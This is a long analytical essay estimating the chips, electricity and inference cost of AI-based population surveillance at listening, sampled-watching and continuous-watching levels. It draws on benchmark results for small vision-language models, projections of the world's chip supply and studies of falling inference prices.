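A cascade that passes on 1 percent of images needs fewer chips than a ten-billion-parameter model that checks everything. But filters that catch most unusual events tend to pass on far more than 1 percent. In one collection, where only 5 percent of images were unusual, the filter in Cerberus could keep more than 95 percent of those while passing on just under half of all the images.

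In *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification*, Puech, Thuau and colleagues (2026) tested a filter with only three million parameters on UCF-Crime, a public collection of 1,900 surveillance videos. About half show crimes, accidents or similar events, and the rest show ordinary activity. The filter forwarded a third of the ordinary videos for further analysis and missed 29.3 percent of the abnormal ones. With a more permissive setting, it forwarded 40 percent of the ordinary videos and missed 22.9 percent of the abnormal ones. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so sharper ones would probably improve these results.

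The larger model can't recover anything the filter has missed. If the filter catches 95 percent of the cases that matter and the larger model recognises 87 percent of what it receives, the two together catch 83 percent. A perfect larger model would raise that only to 95 percent. Of the 8,000 or more potential attackers in Bostrom's example, the filter would miss about 400 at a 5 percent miss rate and more than 2,300 at a 29.3 percent miss rate.

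Someone who prepares an attack for months gives the system many chances to detect them, but the filter's misses are unlikely to be independent. A filter that misses a piece of laboratory equipment on Monday will probably miss it again on Tuesday, and a careful attacker will keep doing whatever has worked so far. If a filter misses 29.3 percent of cases, its chance of missing the same person three times in a row is therefore probably higher than the 2.5 percent expected from independent misses. An operator could measure how much the filter misses by sending a random sample of the discarded images to the larger model, but a small sample would seldom include anyone as rare as Bostrom's attackers.

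### Computing inside cameras and phones

The filter can run outside a data centre. Most commercial surveillance cameras have some video analysis built in, according to Stanley, though older systems recognise only a short list of objects. Small detectors need little computing. *Strictly Causal Streaming Video Anomaly Detection with a Theoretically-Grounded State-Space Core* (2026) describes one that takes 0.7 to 0.8 milliseconds per image on an Apple M3 Pro, a laptop chip. At one image per person every ten seconds, one laptop could check the images of about 12,500 people. However, the detector is less accurate than earlier ones, and its designers had not yet tried it on cheaper hardware.

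A model that can describe images needs far more computing. Sampled watching with ten billion active parameters takes 2 trillion operations per second for each person. The AI processor in a recent high-end phone is fast enough, with a peak of perhaps 35 trillion, but the model would drain the battery. If a phone performs 2 trillion operations per second for each watt, the model draws 1 watt and uses 24 watt-hours a day, more than a typical phone battery holds. A model with two billion parameters would use 4.8 watt-hours a day, about a quarter of the battery. In a tag with a 5-watt-hour battery, it would leave almost nothing for the camera and radio. The tag could instead send its images to the owner's phone over a short-range connection, if the owner had a phone and kept it nearby.

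The phone also has to hold the model in memory. At half a byte per parameter, ten billion parameters take up 5 gigabytes and two billion take up 1 gigabyte. Cheap phones may have only 4 gigabytes for everything they run, and the memory shortage makes it expensive to add more. Fixed cameras with mains power don't run on batteries, but most would need a better processor.

Speech is easier to process on a phone, because the model needs to run only about 85 minutes a day. The most accurate model in *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* took up 4.7 gigabytes, too much for the intended devices. Models about a third that size got 6 to 7 percent of words wrong on average, compared with 5.9 percent for the large one.

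Devices can also reuse answers from the data centre. In *MemoVAD* (2026), a small detector in or near the camera judges most clips itself. It sends a clip to a larger model only if its own result is uncertain and the clip is unlike any it has sent before. It stores the larger model's answers and uses them to judge similar clips later. If everyone's phone ran a two-billion-parameter filter and passed on 1 percent of images, the data centres would need only the 2 million chips for the larger model.

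But putting the filter in billions of phones would give its opponents a copy. They could extract the model and test disguises, objects and camera angles against it until they found some that it missed. The operator could update the filter regularly, but every update would reach the opponents' phones. A filter in a data centre is harder to test, because a failed attempt might alert the police.

### How well small models interpret video

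All these savings depend on whether a cheap model is good enough. Researchers have tested several vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. The results vary widely, even for the same model.

*Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models with two to eight billion parameters could classify each UCF-Crime test video as normal or abnormal from up to 32 images. With a two-sentence instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 90 percent of the videos correctly and detected 87 percent of the abnormal ones. It took 3.7 seconds per video on a workstation with two inexpensive graphics cards.

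Small changes to the instructions had large effects. With a few worked examples added, the same model recognised only 30 percent of the abnormal videos. Asking it to reason step by step reduced that share from 87 to 33 percent and made it almost five times slower. Further training was more reliable. InternVL3-2B, which has two billion parameters, was right 60 percent of the time at first. After about 40 hours of training on similar videos, its accuracy rose to 91 percent with one of the instructions, and it raised about two false alarms in the whole test.

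Models did much worse when they judged one image at a time. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, took one image per second from 950 crime videos, the same rate as continuous watching. They asked four models with about seven billion parameters whether each image showed a particular crime, such as fighting. To check the answers, they inspected 5,909 images themselves and found that 2,342 visibly showed the crime. The table gives the results for those images and the time each model took on a powerful gaming graphics card.

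| Model | Crime images recognised | False alarms on other images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 145 milliseconds |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 350 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 260 milliseconds |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 90 milliseconds |

InstructBLIP found nearly every crime, mainly because it answered yes to almost everything. Qwen2.5-VL was much more selective, raising false alarms on about 0.07 percent of images in 50 videos of ordinary activity. Even at that rate, sampled watching would produce about six false alarms per person per day for each type of crime the operator asked about.

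Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters recognised 87 percent of abnormal videos in one experiment and 25 percent of crime images in the other. The tasks differed in several ways, but the number of images the model processes together probably explains much of the gap. One image of a man holding a television could show a burglary or a delivery, while a sequence might show him climbing in through a window. Even when it classified images separately, Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one image in 67 percent of the crime videos. An operator who wants the higher accuracy has to give the model several images at once, which requires the extra memory and computing that the basic formula leaves out. With one image every ten seconds, many crimes would also end before the camera had taken a useful sequence.

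The chip estimates assume substantial engineering to process images faster than the measured speeds. At 145 milliseconds per image, one gaming card could handle sampled watching of 69 people, so the world would need 116 million cards. Research programs often process one image at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle, while a large service would process images from many people together.

Systems that follow full video serve even fewer people per chip. *MoG-VLM* (2026) uses movement to select which parts of a video to analyze closely. It handles 36 to 44 images a second on an A100, counting those it skips, which is enough for one or two ordinary cameras. *Zoom In, Reason Out* (2026) describes a system for spotting accidents on expressways that runs at 2.65 to 3.13 times real time and explains an event about 3.3 seconds after receiving the video. Some of the models in its comparison couldn't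 keep up with one camera.

More capable models will probably do better, since the models in these experiments are small and several date from 2023 to 2025. But UCF-Crime has been public since 2018, so some models may have seen its videos during training, which could have raised their scores. Stanley reports that when the trade publication IPVM tested a commercial product built on a vision-language model, some results were "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad".

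UCF-Crime also consists mostly of events that a passer-by would recognise, such as fights, fires, robberies and car crashes. Even these can be hard for a model to recognise in poor images. Qwen3-VL-8B, working on its own with the tiny images that Puech and colleagues used, labelled only 13 percent of the violent videos correctly. Bostrom's system would have to identify someone preparing a weapon, even though each step may look like ordinary work. It would need sharper images, a longer memory of what the person has done and probably a larger model, all of which require more chips.

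## Chips and electricity compared with world supply

By the end of 2026, manufacturers will have sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 50 million H100s. With a model of ten billion active parameters, listening to all eight billion people would take 56,000 H100s, including those for transcription, or about 0.1 percent of the total. Sampled watching would take 20 million, or 40 percent. Continuous watching would take 202 million, or about four times the total.

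### How many chips the world has

The figure of 50 million is a projection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, only those sold by the end of September, about 16 million, were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were.

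These figures imply sales of about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in the four quarters of 2026 would be roughly 5, 6, 8 and 10 million, which would bring the total to about 50 million. With the same installation delays, between 31 and 39 million would be operating at the end of the year.

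Shipments of Google's chips are roughly consistent with the projection of 8 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom, which produces the chips, shipped 2 million that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 25% of the projected total, and Google owned about 25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The total could still be wrong by millions. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have ranges that extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Epoch AI covers only the five largest chip designers and does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped. It also found some signs that growth is slowing, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

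Sampled watching would therefore use between half and two-thirds of the chips now operating. If the model also kept notes and reviewed the past hour, monitoring would need about 40 million chips at the cautious efficiency, at least as many as now operate worldwide.

The world's capacity to run AI models is growing faster than its computing speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks and keep long histories in memory, grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing speed. Epoch AI explains that computing speed measures only arithmetic, while the index behind the 4.6-fold figure also covers memory and communication between chips. Newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic speed.

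Sampled watching mostly involves reading separate images, which depends mainly on arithmetic, so the 2.6-fold figure is the better guide to how quickly it is becoming feasible. A system that compared every image with hours of earlier ones would benefit more from the improvements in memory.

### Tokens needed and tokens available

We can also compare the monitoring workload with the number of tokens the world's models process. Listening to everyone would require processing about 1.9 billion tokens a second, sampled watching 800 billion, and continuous watching 8 trillion.

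In May 2026, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers processed about 5 billion tokens a second. Google's platforms handled 1.2 billion of these, probably counting tokens both read and written by models. Listening would have added less than 40 percent to the world total, while sampled watching would have multiplied it by about 160. Google's total and the world total had both been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, the world total might now be around 20 billion tokens a second, a fortieth of what sampled watching needs.

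The chips could process far more tokens than this if they did nothing else. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could process if they all ran Kimi K2.6, the open model with 32 billion active parameters. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes.

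| Tokens read for each request | Tokens written for each request | World total written per second | World total read per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

The last column is the number of tokens written multiplied by the ratio of tokens read to tokens written. If the other 60 percent of the world's chips performed equally well, the totals for short requests would be 400 billion tokens read and 50 billion written each second.

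Sampled watching would need twice that reading capacity. Writing a 50-token note for every image would also require generating 40 billion tokens a second, or 13 million a month for each person. Epoch AI estimated that those Nvidia chips could generate at most 7 million a month for each person.

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. By the end of 2026, the world's chips could read almost 1.4 trillion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, and sampled watching would use nearly 60 percent of that capacity. This estimate is more favourable than the count of 65 million chips for a model of that size because Epoch AI assumed 4-bit numbers and more efficient use of the chips.

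Chips are scarce even though the world processes only a small fraction of the tokens it could. Many chips train models, run experiments or choose which posts and advertisements people see online. Many of the tokens also come from models larger than Kimi K2.6 or from requests with long histories, which take more computing. Very few chips are idle, so an operator would have to take them away from this work.

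### From chips to gigawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Epoch AI, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. At 1,400 watts per chip, sampled watching would take 28 gigawatts, or 245 terawatt-hours a year. Continuous watching would take about ten times as much.

Newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1,090 watts each, including overhead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's less efficient site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,570 watts each.

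The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power requirement of the world's AI chips at just over 10 gigawatts. That figure appears to cover the chips alone, and doubling it gives about 1,330 watts per H100 equivalent. Nvidia's GB200 draws up to about 1,200 watts per chip but does as much computing as 2.5 H100s.

| Basis | Watts per H100-equivalent, with overhead | Sampled watching | Continuous watching |
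|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,570 | 31 GW | 317 GW |
| H100 | 1,400 | 28 GW | 283 GW |
| World stock in January 2026 | 1,330 | 27 GW | 269 GW |
| OpenAI's data centres, end of 2025 | 1,090 | 22 GW | 220 GW |
| GB200 | 960 | 19 GW | 194 GW |

OpenAI's figure is a reasonable choice for a system built today because it reflects real data centres with a mix of fairly recent chips. At 1,090 watts each, the chips for sampled watching would use 191 terawatt-hours a year.

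Tags would use less electricity than the chips, except for listening. A tag draws between 0.05 and 0.65 watts, depending on the level. If charging losses and extra cameras raised this to 1 watt, eight billion tags would draw 8 gigawatts. Fixed cameras would need much more power because they usually run continuously. Twelve billion of them at 3 watts each would draw 36 gigawatts, more than the chips that would interpret their images in sampled watching.

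The networks' energy use is less certain. Suppose they now use 300 terawatt-hours a year to carry 10 zettabytes. If energy use rose in proportion to traffic, the 2.5 zettabytes from sampled watching would add 75 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 8.6 gigawatts. The real increase would probably be smaller, because network equipment draws much of its power even when it carries little traffic. Storing a year of sampled images would take about 84 million disks of 30 terabytes, which would draw 0.8 gigawatts at 10 watts each.

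| Part of the system | Listening | Sampled watching | Continuous watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, with overhead | 0.06 GW | 22 GW | 220 GW |
| Tags | 0.4 GW | 0.9 GW | 5 GW |
| Networks | 0.1 GW | 8.6 GW | 86 GW |
| Storage for one year | 0.01 GW | 0.8 GW | 8 GW |
| Total | 0.6 GW | 32 GW | 320 GW |

The listening column assumes that devices send only their owners' speech. Listening would take about half the electricity that one large nuclear reactor produces, mostly to run the microphones.

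### The share of the world's electricity

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and expected them to use 950 by 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) put world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours. In the table, the share of data-centre use counts only the chips, while the last column also includes tags, networks and storage.

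| Level | H100-equivalents | Total power | Chips' use compared with all data centres in 2025 | Total use compared with world electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 56,000 | 0.6 GW | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Sampled watching | 20 million | 32 GW | 39% | 1% |
| Continuous watching | 202 million | 320 GW | 400% | 10% |

If sampled watching needed 40 million chips instead of 20 million, its electricity use would rise to 79 percent of data-centre use and 1.7 percent of world use.

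The world could generate enough electricity for any of the three levels. The IEA expects world consumption to grow by 3.6 percent in 2026, or about 1,030 terawatt-hours. At that rate, sampled watching would use as much electricity as the world adds in just over three months, and continuous watching as much as it adds in less than three years. Solar power alone will produce about 600 terawatt-hours more in 2026 than in 2025, twice what sampled watching needs.

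Electricity would also be a minor expense. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost less than $3 per person per year for sampled watching and about $28 for continuous watching. The data centres would cost much more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the chips and buildings would cost $1 trillion for sampled watching, about as much as the whole industry is investing in AI this year, and $10 trillion for continuous watching. Newer chips would reduce both sums, because performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

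A screening cascade could run a two-billion-parameter filter on phones or tags and send 1 percent of images to a model with 100 billion active parameters in data centres. The data centres would then need 2 million chips, 4 percent of those sold, and 2.2 gigawatts, a tenth of what they would need to check every image with a ten-billion-parameter model. The filters would draw another 1.6 gigawatts from people's batteries, though many cheap phones couldn't run them.

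### Who has the chips now

Cawley (2026) reports in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* that tenants occupy new data-centre space as soon as builders finish it and that vacancies are shrinking worldwide. With new computing capacity taken up this quickly, a government that wanted 20 million chips this year would have to take most of them from someone else.

The five leading AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had the most, at 1.74 million, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Seizing all these chips would have allowed sampled watching of 2.4 billion people, but it would have shut down ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Well over half of the world's AI chips were used elsewhere, including by smaller AI companies and cloud customers and in systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

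Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what displaced users would lose. The company had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and its annual revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even if it had doubled its chips by then, each would have brought in about $19,000 a year. If users earning that much per chip lost 20 million chips, they would lose $375 billion a year in sales, or 0.3 percent of world GDP. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about the same.

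A government could reduce the loss by displacing the least valuable uses first. But sales understate the full loss, because many customers get more value from AI than they pay for.

Demand for chips also seems unlikely to fall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year, faster than the world total. Together they used 15 to 20 percent of operating chips at the end of 2025. If they kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80 percent within five years.

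The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If those shares apply to all 50 million H100-equivalents, the United States has about 36 million and China about 5 million, which each could compare with the number it would need for sampled watching of its own people.

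| Region | Chips | Chips needed for sampled watching | Share of its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 million | 0.9 million | 2% |
| China | 5 million | 3.5 million | 71% |
| Rest of the world | 9 million | 16 million | 176% |

The United States could therefore watch its own population by sampling without much disruption to other users. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, might be enough on its own. It has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to watch about 590 million people by sampling, or 300 million if the system also keeps notes.

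China would need most of its chips for sampled watching, but only about 10,000 H100-equivalents to listen to everyone. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, ten times what listening would need.

Most other governments would have to send their recordings to data centres abroad. The host country would then have access to the recordings, or at least the power to switch the system off. Concentrating the work in a few large sites would also make the system easier to attack. The IEA notes that data centres have already been targets in conflict zones.

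### How long it takes to build more

A one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. The chips for sampled watching would fill about 22 such centres. Builders can work on many sites at once, so construction time alone wouldn't prevent a government from having the system in 2029. But the sites would compete with other projects for chips, power equipment and electricians.

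Estimates of how much data-centre capacity the industry can build each year differ. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) defended a forecast by SemiAnalysis, the research firm run by Dylan Patel, that the world would add 43 gigawatts in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed about 25. Ontiveros and colleagues replied that 40 sites with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts were already at an advanced stage of construction, most of them more than half finished. Sampled watching would take half of the capacity added in 2027 on the SemiAnalysis forecast, and almost 90 percent on Gerstner's.

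The IEA is more cautious than either, with a 2030 projection that implies the average power draw of data centres will rise by only about 11 gigawatts a year. Data centres rarely use their full capacity, which explains part of the gap, but even at 60 percent use, the 24 gigawatts of capacity nearing completion would add about 14 gigawatts of average draw in one year. The IEA's implied growth therefore looks low for 2027, though shortages could still slow construction after that.

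Several of those shortages take longer to fix than a building takes to finish. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and the advanced packaging that joins chips to memory as bottlenecks, on a timescale of two to six years. The shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Spending more doesn't remove these delays quickly, because manufacturers must first build factories and a new power line may need permits from every district it crosses.

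Some American developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by installing gas generators at the data centre. According to the IEA, such a site needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, so that it can keep running when a generator fails or the load jumps. The 22 gigawatts of chips in sampled watching would therefore need 29 to 37 gigawatts of generators. The IEA expects gas generators to power about 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2030. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025.

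The electricity demand from monitoring would be easy to plan for, because cameras on a fixed schedule would produce nearly constant computing work. Power companies can serve a steady load with less spare equipment than a variable one. The load in an AI data centre, for example, can change by more than half of its capacity within a second.

The supply of chips for continuous watching depends on whether the sales boom lasts. Continuous watching would take 202 million H100-equivalents. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total sales will pass that number in mid-2028 and reach 1.9 billion by the end of 2030, about a tenth of which would be enough for continuous watching. But to sustain that growth at the current rate of improvement in performance per dollar, spending would have to grow by about 68 percent a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach almost $8 trillion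 in 2030, or 6 percent of this year's world GDP. Epoch AI argues that growth on this scale would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

Electricity would also be an obstacle. The IEA expects all data centres together to draw an average of 108 gigawatts in 2030. Even if none of that went to other computing, it would run only about 100 million H100-equivalents at 1,090 watts each, half the number needed for continuous watching. Running 1.9 billion H100-equivalents on the same electricity would require chips about 19 times as efficient as those in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

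## How falling inference prices change the total

An operator who waited a year would probably pay less to interpret the same images. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel expects the price to fall tenfold every year. At that rate, interpreting the images would cost less than Bostrom's $140 per person by the spring of 2028. If only the chips improved, reaching that price would take until 2034. Published estimates of the rate cover almost the whole range between these two rates, mainly because they measure different things.

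### The price of a fixed capability

The fixed-capability price of AI is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance from any model. It falls when a cheaper model reaches that level, whereas the price of a particular model rarely changes after its release. Suppose an operator needs a model that can tell a packet of medicine from a sandwich, and the cheapest model that can do this today costs $8 per million tokens. If a $2 model can do it next year, the fixed-capability price will have fallen to a quarter of what it was, even if the first model still costs $8.

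Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach the same score. The cost fell only about threefold over those eight months because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. That rate is equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

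This price falls for several reasons. Developers train small models to imitate the answers of large ones, a technique called distillation. Better software gets more tokens out of each chip, newer models use fewer tokens to reach an answer, and newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Competition can also force sellers to accept less profit.

### What researchers have measured

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it costs to run a model through a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They took each model's lowest price from archived copies of a comparison website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both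 score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

*log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time*

The value of *c* shows how quickly the cost falls for models with the same score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for the science questions and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. The estimate for software problems was 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 data points, and its 90 percent interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

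To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked at open models, which many companies can run, so competition leaves little room for profit. The cost fell about 4.6-fold a year for the science questions and 4.7-fold for mathematics. The researchers estimated that cheaper hardware cut costs by 30 percent a year, which leaves an improvement of just over threefold a year from algorithms.

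Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many AI companies. They estimated how a model's price depends on its capability, speed and other features, and how the price of the same features changed between February 2024 and October 2026. That price fell by 71 percent a year, or 3.45-fold, because new models offered more for the money. The list prices of unchanged models fell by only 14 percent a year. With more weight on heavily used models, those list prices rose by about 11 percent, because the introductory prices of two popular models went up.

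Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied a similar method to more models and found that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026, possibly in part because chip rents were rising in some of those months.

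Chips have improved more slowly than models. Epoch AI measured an inflation-adjusted gain of 49 percent a year in performance per dollar, but the gain was uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Source | What stays the same | Yearly fall in price | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Benchmark score | 91% | 11.7 |
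| Gundlach and colleagues, science | Benchmark score | 81% | 5.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability and other features | 71% | 3.45 |
| Zhu | Capability | 40% | 1.67 |
| Epoch AI | Amount of chip performance | 33% | 1.49 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model itself | 14% | 1.16 |

### Why the estimates differ

In mathematics, the 11.7-fold fall in the price of a fixed level of capability breaks down into factors of about 1.4 from hardware, 3.3 from algorithms and 2.5 from lower profits, if the gap between open models and the whole sample is a fair measure of competition. A government that ran an open model on its own chips would already avoid the seller's profit, so it would gain only from better hardware and algorithms. The 4.6-fold fall from those two factors is a better guide to its costs than the full 11.7-fold fall.

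The estimates also differ because the studies include different models. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates track the models that offer the best value, which an operator would presumably choose, while the other two studies average over many models that offer poor value. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the yearly price fall for the science questions shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold, close to the estimate from OpenRouter.

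Zhu's figures start in 2025, after much of the fastest change. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds a break in the trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents per million tokens. By Du's measure, the quality available for a given price rose about fourfold during 2024 and only 3.5 percent over the following year.

Some studies measure the price per task instead of per token, which can give very different results when models write long chains of reasoning. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost per task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's own figures show no clear fall in cost per task, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models in the data behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, so they can't rule out a fall.

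A calculation based partly on the same data also gives a figure in the middle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) pools four estimates of algorithmic progress and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate is Gundlach and colleagues' threefold figure for open models on the science questions. Multiplying 2.5 by the 1.49-fold gain in chip performance per dollar gives 3.7, only slightly more than 3.45. But the other three estimates are for training efficiency, which may improve at a different rate.

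### When interpretation would cost $140

The time until inference alone reaches Bostrom's $140 depends on today's cost and the yearly rate:

*years = log(today's cost ÷ $140) ÷ log(times cheaper each year)*

Listening already costs only 73 cents per person, far below the threshold. For the other two levels, the table starts in December 2026 at Patel's price of 10 cents per million tokens.

| Times cheaper each year | Sampled watching, now $315 | Continuous watching, now $3,154 |
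|---|---|---|
| 10 (Patel) | 0.4 years, April 2027 | 1.4 years, April 2028 |
| 5 | 0.5 years, June 2027 | 1.9 years, November 2028 |
| 3.45 | 0.7 years, August 2027 | 2.5 years, June 2029 |
| 1.67 | 1.6 years, July 2028 | 6.1 years, January 2033 |
| 1.49 (hardware alone) | 2.0 years, December 2028 | 7.8 years, September 2034 |

The cost of sampled watching falls to $140 within about two years at any of these rates. The rate matters much more for continuous watching, which needs a 22.5-fold fall to reach the same figure.

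An operator that rented chips and ran an open model would start from a lower cost for continuous monitoring, about $1,250 per person today, including the overheads. That cost would reach $140 in 1.8 years if inference prices fell 3.45-fold a year, or in 5.5 years with hardware gains alone.

Sampled watching would take longer to become cheap enough if it needed a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2. It would start at $25,229 per person and take 4.2 years if prices fell 3.45-fold a year. But prices for the most capable models may fall faster. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest group's scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest group's fell only 1.7-fold. At the 31-fold rate, Fable's performance would be cheap enough in about 18 months.

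### Patel's forecast to 2030

The table extends Patel's $31.5 billion for American cameras to 2030, at his tenfold rate and at the slower ones.

| Times cheaper each year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Patel) | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $32 million | $3 million |
| 5 | $31.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $252 million | $50 million |
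| 3.45 | $31.5 billion | $9.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $768 million | $223 million |
| 1.67 | $31.5 billion | $18.9 billion | $11.3 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 1.49 | $31.5 billion | $21.1 billion | $14.2 billion | $9.5 billion | $6.4 billion |

Patel compares the 2030 cost with that of remodelling the White House. In late 2025, President Trump put the cost of its new ballroom at about $400 million. Inference in 2030 would cost less than that at any of the three faster rates, so the comparison doesn't depend on a tenfold fall. At the two slower rates it would cost more, but a government that wanted the system could easily afford $6.4 billion a year.

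The figure of $3 million is also hard to believe because of the electricity required. With a model of ten billion active parameters and the data centres of late 2025, the electricity to interpret these images would cost about $190 million a year. Patel's rate would require the same work to use about 60 times less energy by 2030. This is possible in principle, because algorithmic progress of threefold a year would reduce the computing 81-fold in four years. But if that whole 81-fold saving came from shrinking the model, one with about 120 million active parameters would have to perform as well in 2030 as one with ten billion does now.

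Storage would also cost more than inference by 2030. Keeping 30 days of images from 100 million cameras would take about $13 million worth of disks a year at today's prices, four times Patel's implied inference cost for 2030.

### From science questions to camera images

None of the three main price studies measured the price of watching a camera feed. Gundlach and colleagues used questions about science, mathematics and software. Zhu's index covers only text and code, and OpenRouter's customers mostly use models for programming and other technical work.

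Some of the savings on these tasks wouldn't help an operator much. GPT-5.2 was cheaper than o4-mini on FrontierMath because it wrote far fewer tokens, even though each token cost about three times as much. A monitoring system mostly processes input, and the number of input tokens depends on the cameras. A model that reasoned more briefly would save almost nothing if it still took in 1,000 tokens for every image.

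The posted price of cheap input tokens has hardly changed recently. Du lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents per million tokens in February 2025, and GPT-6 Luna cost the same in September 2026. If Luna is the better model, the price of its level of performance has fallen. But an operator that already found Gemini 2.0 Flash good enough would have saved nothing by switching to Luna, and would need a smaller, cheaper model to reduce its costs. Du found a few models at one cent per million tokens in March 2026. If one of those could interpret images well enough, sampled watching would cost $32 per person.

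Taking simple notes on a camera feed may not require a very capable model, in which case the slow 1.7-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest-scoring models could be the most relevant. At that rate, the cost of continuous watching would take almost six years to fall to $140.

Small models may also stop improving. Epoch AI suggests that below a certain number of parameters a model is probably too small for difficult general tasks, however well its developers train it. It also says that distilled models seem more brittle than larger ones and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Brittleness would be a serious problem for an operator looking for rare events, because a small model might match a large one on a million ordinary kitchens but fail on the one where somebody was making a bomb.

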